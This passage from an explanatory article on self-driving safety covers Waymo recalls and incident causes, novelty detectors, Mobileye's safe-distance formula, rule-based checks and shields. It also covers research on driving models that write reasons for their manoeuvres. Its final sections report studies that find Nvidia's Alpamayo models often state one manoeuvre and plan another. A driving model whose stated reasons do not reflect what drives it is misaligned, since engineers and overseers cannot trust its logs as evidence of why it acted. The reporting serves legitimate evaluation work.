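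Waymo linked 12 school-bus citations, all from a period of about seven weeks, to the fault in its December recall. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Nobody can say whether the cars were worse than human drivers without knowing how often each commits a violation per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered one. Five other vehicles passed one bus in Austin, which suggests that human drivers don't set a high standard.

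A single update can also give every car in a fleet the same fault, whereas one person's bad habit does not spread to other drivers. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May. Estimates like Good-Turing's assume that events are independent. Such clusters violate that assumption, and averaging over many months hides them. A shared fault is also easier to repair everywhere, provided that the engineers have found the right cause. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks in November 2025.

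Finally, a company can keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. After the flood and construction incidents, Waymo sensibly stopped driving in some weather and on freeways, but people still drive in those conditions. A fair comparison with human drivers has to match the roads and the weather, and even then it applies only where and when the robotaxis run.

### Where each chain broke

In the school-bus and flood recalls, the cars reacted to the bus or the water before they made their mistakes, so more labelled pictures of either would probably not have prevented them. Clear priorities might have, but the next incident might still have happened because the system failed to recognise a construction zone. The table can't show which kind of failure is most common on the road, because agencies and companies act on events that are serious, repeated or caught on video. Several of its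 entries also rely on Waymo's description of its own software.

| Case | Where the chain broke | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | crossing trailer not detected as an obstacle | NTSB finding |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | pedestrian detected but misclassified; path prediction reset; braking delayed | NTSB finding |
| Tesla, poor visibility, 2024 | not established | NHTSA investigation |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | car stopped or was stopping for the bus, then wrongly set off | Waymo's recall report |
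| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | car stopped; remote assistant wrongly answered that the signals were off | NTSB, preliminary |
| Waymo, other school-bus incidents after the fix | not established | NHTSA recall query |
| Waymo, San Antonio flood, April 2026 | possible danger detected; car slowed but did not stop | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, Phoenix construction, April 2026 | closure signs not recognised | Waymo's recall report |
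| Waymo, Bay Area construction, May 2026 | zone not recognised, wrong priority, or both | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic, recall of November 2026 | officer's directions followed at first; later step not established | Waymo's public statement |

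## Novelty detectors, safety rules and reasoning models in driving

Engineers have tried to guard against failed recognition and wrong decisions by adding components to learned perception systems. Novelty detectors flag unfamiliar images, and explicit rules check the perception system's output or limit what the car may do. Since 2024, some driving systems have also included language models that write a reason for each manoeuvre.

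### Scoring how familiar an image is

In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using a classifier's own output to detect unfamiliar images. If no label's softmax probability reaches a set threshold, the system treats the image as novel.

Weitang Liu and colleagues suggested a different calculation in 2020, the energy score. For label scores s₁ to sₖ, the two are

maximum-probability score = the largest e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ)

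energy score = log(e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ)

A low value suggests an unfamiliar image in both cases. (Liu and colleagues define energy with the opposite sign.) The table gives both values for three invented outputs of a network with three labels.

| Output | Car | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Maximum probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10 | 2 | 1 | 99.95% | 10.0 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 50.6% | 2.7 |
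| Low scores, clear winner | 2 | −6 | −7 | 99.95% | 2.0 |

Both methods separate the first output from the second, but only the energy score separates the first from the third, because softmax depends on the differences between the scores and not on how high they are. The height is useful because an image that resembles nothing in the training data often gets low scores for every label. Low scores aren't guaranteed, though. Scores can grow without limit far from the training data, so the energy score can also make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

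Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Across six collections of unfamiliar pictures, the detector wrongly accepted an average of 51% using the maximum-probability score and 33% using the energy score.

Novelty detectors work much better on images that are clearly different from the training images than on similar ones. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, measures the AUC, here the chance that a familiar image gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the maximum-probability score reached 85.2% on clearly different images but 76.0% on objects closely related to ImageNet's own categories. The energy score reached 89.5% and 75.9%, respectively. SCALE, a method published the following year, rescales values inside the network before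 computing the energy, which raised the energy score's results to 96.5% and 81.4%. A motorised unicycle looks a lot like a bicycle, so it belongs with the harder, closely related group.

For driving, a detector also has to find where in the picture the unknown object is. SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Robin Chan and colleagues released in 2021, contains street scenes with things such as animals and odd vehicles that standard driving datasets don't label. When set to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to these objects, the maximum-probability score also flagged 72% of the ordinary pixels. By 2023 a method called RbA, trained partly on pictures with unrelated objects pasted in, had cut that to about 5%. RbA did less well when whole objects were counted instead of pixels, scoring about 52 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

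False alarms matter because strange scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains an unknown object, and a detector always flags such scenes but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. It will raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. A car can't brake hard for all of them, and false alarms led Uber's engineers to add the one-second delay that mattered in the Tempe crash. Even when an alarm is real, the car still has to decide whether to stop, steer around the object or drive over it.

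### When novelty detection can't be learned

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that there are limits to how far more time and data can improve a detector's score. Zhen Fang, Li and colleagues extended the proof to the AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar images, gets ever closer to the best achievable result as the number of those images grows. This must hold for any unfamiliar data from the range under consideration.

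Detection isn't learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. To see why, suppose that one training image in ten shows a bicycle so far away that it could equally be a motorised unicycle. Consider two cities:

- In the first, the only unknown objects are sofas that have fallen off lorries. The best detector accepts the distant shapes as familiar.
- In the second, the only unknown objects are distant unicycles. If both kinds of error count equally, the best detector rejects the distant shapes, because a false alarm on 10% of familiar images costs less than missing every unicycle.

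The training images are the same in both cities, so any method produces the same detector for both. If the detector accepts the distant shapes, it misses every unicycle in the second city. If it rejects them, it raises false alarms in the first city for no benefit. More pictures of bicycles wouldn't help, because they provide no information about the unknown objects.

Detection can also be unlearnable when the two kinds of image never overlap. Zhen Fang and colleagues showed that, in that case, ordinary fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

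The theory does show that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, which fits the higher scores on such images in OpenOOD. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, which doesn't require one amount of data to suffice for every case. The proofs rule out a single detector that works everywhere, so a developer has to make assumptions about the unknown objects, and these may be wrong.

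### A safe distance to the car ahead

Another approach is to write down traffic rules and physics, which don't depend on which objects were in the training data. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a set of formulas for driving without causing accidents, and the best known gives the safe distance to the car in front.

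The formula assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. If v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration, b its braking and B the front car's braking, the safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if that comes out negative.

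Take two cars at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead:

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.
- The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

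If the rear car keeps this distance and the assumptions hold, it won't hit the car in front. A network doesn't have to learn this rule from examples, and the rule applies even to car models that have never been photographed.

However, if perception misses the front car, the program has no w and no distance to compare with d, so it lets the rear car continue at 20 m/s or speed up. Suppose perception first detects a stationary car in the lane when it is 30 m away. With w = 0, the safe distance is 65 m, so the rear car is already too close when the rule first applies. Even if the rear car responds in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 9 m/s, or 20 mph.

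Smaller errors in perception also weaken the guarantee. If the front car is travelling at 10 m/s but the program measures its speed as 20 m/s, it will calculate a safe distance of 40 m when the correct figure is 59 m. When snow halves the braking of both cars, the safe distance rises from 40 m to about 70 m, but the program will use the larger figure only if it receives data showing that the road is slippery.

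Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues addressed perception separately, proposing several sensing systems that developers test one at a time. If two systems each miss one car in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same car once in a million. But two systems are likely to fail together on unusual objects and in bad weather, so the real rate could be much higher.

### Rules that check what perception reports

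Rules can also act earlier, on the output of perception. Eleonora Giunchiglia and colleagues published ROAD-R in 2022 to test whether detectors' predictions fit obvious facts about traffic. They took videos of driving in Oxford with labels for road users, their actions and their locations, and wrote 243 logical requirements for the labels. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once. All six detectors they tested often broke the requirements, and at many of the confidence thresholds tested, most predictions broke at least one.

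A program can remove such contradictions by changing the labels as little as possible. If a detector gives the same light a probability of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, and the threshold is 0.5, the program keeps "red" and drops "green". Giunchiglia and colleagues found that enforcing the requirements could also make detection more accurate. But if the light was actually green, the corrected output satisfies the rule and is still wrong. Missing a pedestrian altogether also breaks no requirement, because there is no label to contradict.

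*Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, by Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, uses softer rules, which make a label more or less plausible instead of forbidding it. Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One rule is roughly that an object on the pavement and close to a traffic signal is probably a pedestrian. If "on the pavement" has a truth value of 0.9 and "close to a traffic signal" has 0.8, their combined value is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The rule is satisfied if "pedestrian" is at least 0.7. If the network gives "pedestrian" only 0.4, the shortfall is 0.3, and the program adds a penalty of 0.3² times the rule's weight. It then looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty over all the rules.

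The team learned the weights from labelled street scenes, which also exposed bad rules. They had expected objects near a traffic sign to be pedestrians more often, but the learned weight for that rule was practically zero. They also added artificial fog, frost, snow and glare to test pictures. The network's scores for pedestrians, signs and signals fell sharply, while the scores from the rules hardly changed, and combining the two worked better than using the network alone.

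However, the experiment gave the rules a large advantage. The outlines of the objects came from human annotations, and the corruption left them intact, so the program always had each object's location and only had to choose among three labels. Adilova and colleagues also chose a small network, partly because its limited performance would make a benefit easy to see. The experiment showed that context can help to name an object in fog, but it didn't test the rules on objects that fog had hidden.

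Plausibility rules have a further problem in strange scenes, which break the expectations the rules rely on. For example, someone carrying a large potted palm across the road can look like a walking plant, which a rule might reject as implausible. In an overview, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, Gilpin and Ilievski point out that common sense should have told Uber's car that an object moving in the middle of the road was probably a pedestrian. That rule is sensible, but Uber's system already contained similar assumptions, such as that bicycles follow their lane, and these helped lead it to predict the wrong path for Elaine Herzberg. Gilpin and Ilievski list the brittleness of rules among the limits of the approach. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) propose checking a whole graph of objects and their relations. This gives the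 rules more context, but someone still has to decide which relations are plausible.

### Rules that block or choose actions

A shield is a program that sits between a learned driver and the controls. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the idea in 2017 for systems trained by reward. The designer specifies what must never happen and supplies a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. Before each step, the shield finds and blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden state. If the requirement were the RSS rule, the shield would block "accelerate" whenever the gap was shorter than the safe distance. Unlike a penalty during training, a shield also works in situations that were absent from the learned driver's training.

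A shield can act only on the information it receives, so it won't block anything if perception fails to report the standing car. It might help more when perception is right but the priorities are wrong, as in the school-bus recall, provided somebody had written the requirement.

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) applies the rules during training instead. The rules use the positions of pedestrians and vehicles to adjust how much the reward favours safety, speed or comfort. In the CARLA driving simulator, this improved emergency braking at different levels of traffic and visibility. The rules affect what the system learns, but they don't block any actions once the car is driving.

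The old difficulty with hand-written vision was writing enough rules for every scene. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests three to six rules for each scene. A logic solver combines them with fixed safety rules, puts emergencies first, and selects one of nine actions and one of six speeds. A neural network then plans the path. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, planned paths led to collisions 0.075% of the time and were 0.57 m from the human driver's path on average. Both figures were better than those of MomAD, the purely learned system used for comparison.

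The language model receives only a list of facts from perception, such as each object's category, distance, speed and heading. Neither the model nor the solver can take account of anything missing from that list. The solver's logic is exact, but its decision reaches the planning network only as a set of learned numbers that influence the path, so the path may not follow that decision exactly.

### Models that write down a reason

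A vision-language-action model reads camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path for the car. Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA was an early large example. The EMMA paper reported that planning improved by 6.7% when the model first described the important objects and the intended manoeuvre.

*Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) describes a model of this kind trained specifically for rare scenes. Nvidia had 80,000 hours of driving data from 25 countries and prepared 700,000 video clips with short explanations that link a decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. During use, the model first writes an explanation. A second network then turns the images and the explanation into a path for the next six seconds.

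The main planning result comes from Nvidia's own collection of difficult scenes. The model proposed six paths, and the team measured how far the best of them was from the path the human driver took:

| What the model learned to output | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| Path only | 0.994 m |
| Short action label, then path | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.868 m |

This is the 12% improvement that Nvidia advertises. About half of it came with the short action labels, which contain no reasons. The measure also counts the human driver's path as correct, and the car's own mistakes can't build up during the test.

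Reasoning models can reduce some driving errors in a simulator. Cao and colleagues ran 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11% (about 13 scenes to 8). Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3% (about three scenes to two), with widely overlapping error ranges. The distance driven between events for which the car was responsible hardly changed, from 0.86 km to 0.87 km. The simulated traffic replayed recorded movements and didn't react to the car. Nvidia also reported that a test car had driven through complex city traffic without human intervention, but it gave no mileage.

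The full calculation, including the written explanation, took 99 milliseconds, compared with 29 for the version that outputs only a path. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.4 m in the extra 70 milliseconds. This short delay is worthwhile if the explanation prevents a mistake.

Waymo described a different division of labour in December 2025. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model, built on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle that the car may have room to pass, though turning back is wiser. Both feed a network that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path, and a separate check validates the path. The car therefore doesn't have to wait for the language model to produce text before it reacts to a child running into the road. So far, the slower model's benefit in rare scenes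 is a company claim, because Waymo's description included no figures for it.

### Whether the stated reason moves the car

A written reason is useful to engineers only if it matches what the car does, and Nvidia's own results show that it may not. After ordinary training, a small version of the model had a consistency score of 0.62, meaning roughly that the path matched the stated manoeuvre in 62% of cases. Further training that rewarded only good explanations improved them, but consistency fell to 0.53 and the paths got slightly worse. Adding a reward for consistency raised the score to 0.85.

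In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, independently tested the released models. They selected scenes in which a model's explanation committed it to going left or right, then checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and test scenes | Scenes with a stated side | Path ended on that side |
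|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia's public scenes | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's public scenes | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's public scenes | 155 | 71 (46%) |

By this measure, the direction in an Alpamayo explanation was about as informative as a coin toss. The measure may be too harsh, because many explanations describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still ends up on the right. The released Alpamayo-R1 also lacked the reward-based training that had raised consistency in Nvidia's experiment, according to Manalu and colleagues. Alpamayo-1.5 had reward-based training but did no better.

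A second experiment avoids the problem of bends. It kept the images the same, rewrote the model's explanation to call for a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the path moved, minus the movement caused by a rewording that kept the meaning. For Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was 0.64 m on average, compared with 3.28 m when the cameras were blanked. So the words influenced the path, but at most about a fifth as much as the images did. AutoVLA reacted more when its explanation was missing than when the meaning changed, which suggests that it needed some text there but that the meaning mattered little. For a fourth model, ORION, changing the manoeuvre in the explanation had no more effect than rewording it.

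When Manalu and colleagues erased the object given as the reason in a model's explanation, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. In some cases, though, the model's path stayed much the same.

A car with a mistaken explanation is better off following its cameras, so an explanation's weak influence on driving isn't always bad for safety. But it makes explanations less useful as evidence. If the log contains "slow down for the pedestrian", an engineer can't conclude that the car slowed for that reason, or that it would slow for the next pedestrian.

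*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affect the car. For example, if a scene has a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a parked car on the hard shoulder, the light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would matter after stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9% of such questions right, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while a general-purpose model with the same language component got 70.6%. Alpamayo-1.5's score may understate its understanding, because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong and training on driving may have made it worse at answering questions.

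Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to how closely the planned paths matched the human ones (a correlation of −0.1). Chembu and colleagues also replaced explanations with contradictory ones, and Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't change, but they tested only one scene. The KAIST experiment is better evidence because it used hundreds of scenes, and it found a small effect.

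Neither group tested whether Alpamayo drives more safely than a system without explanations. *CausalDriveBench* uses the nuScenes recordings, which mostly show ordinary city traffic. Manalu and colleagues measured how far paths moved, not whether they got better. The evidence for the reported gains on rare scenes therefore still comes from Nvidia's own tests.
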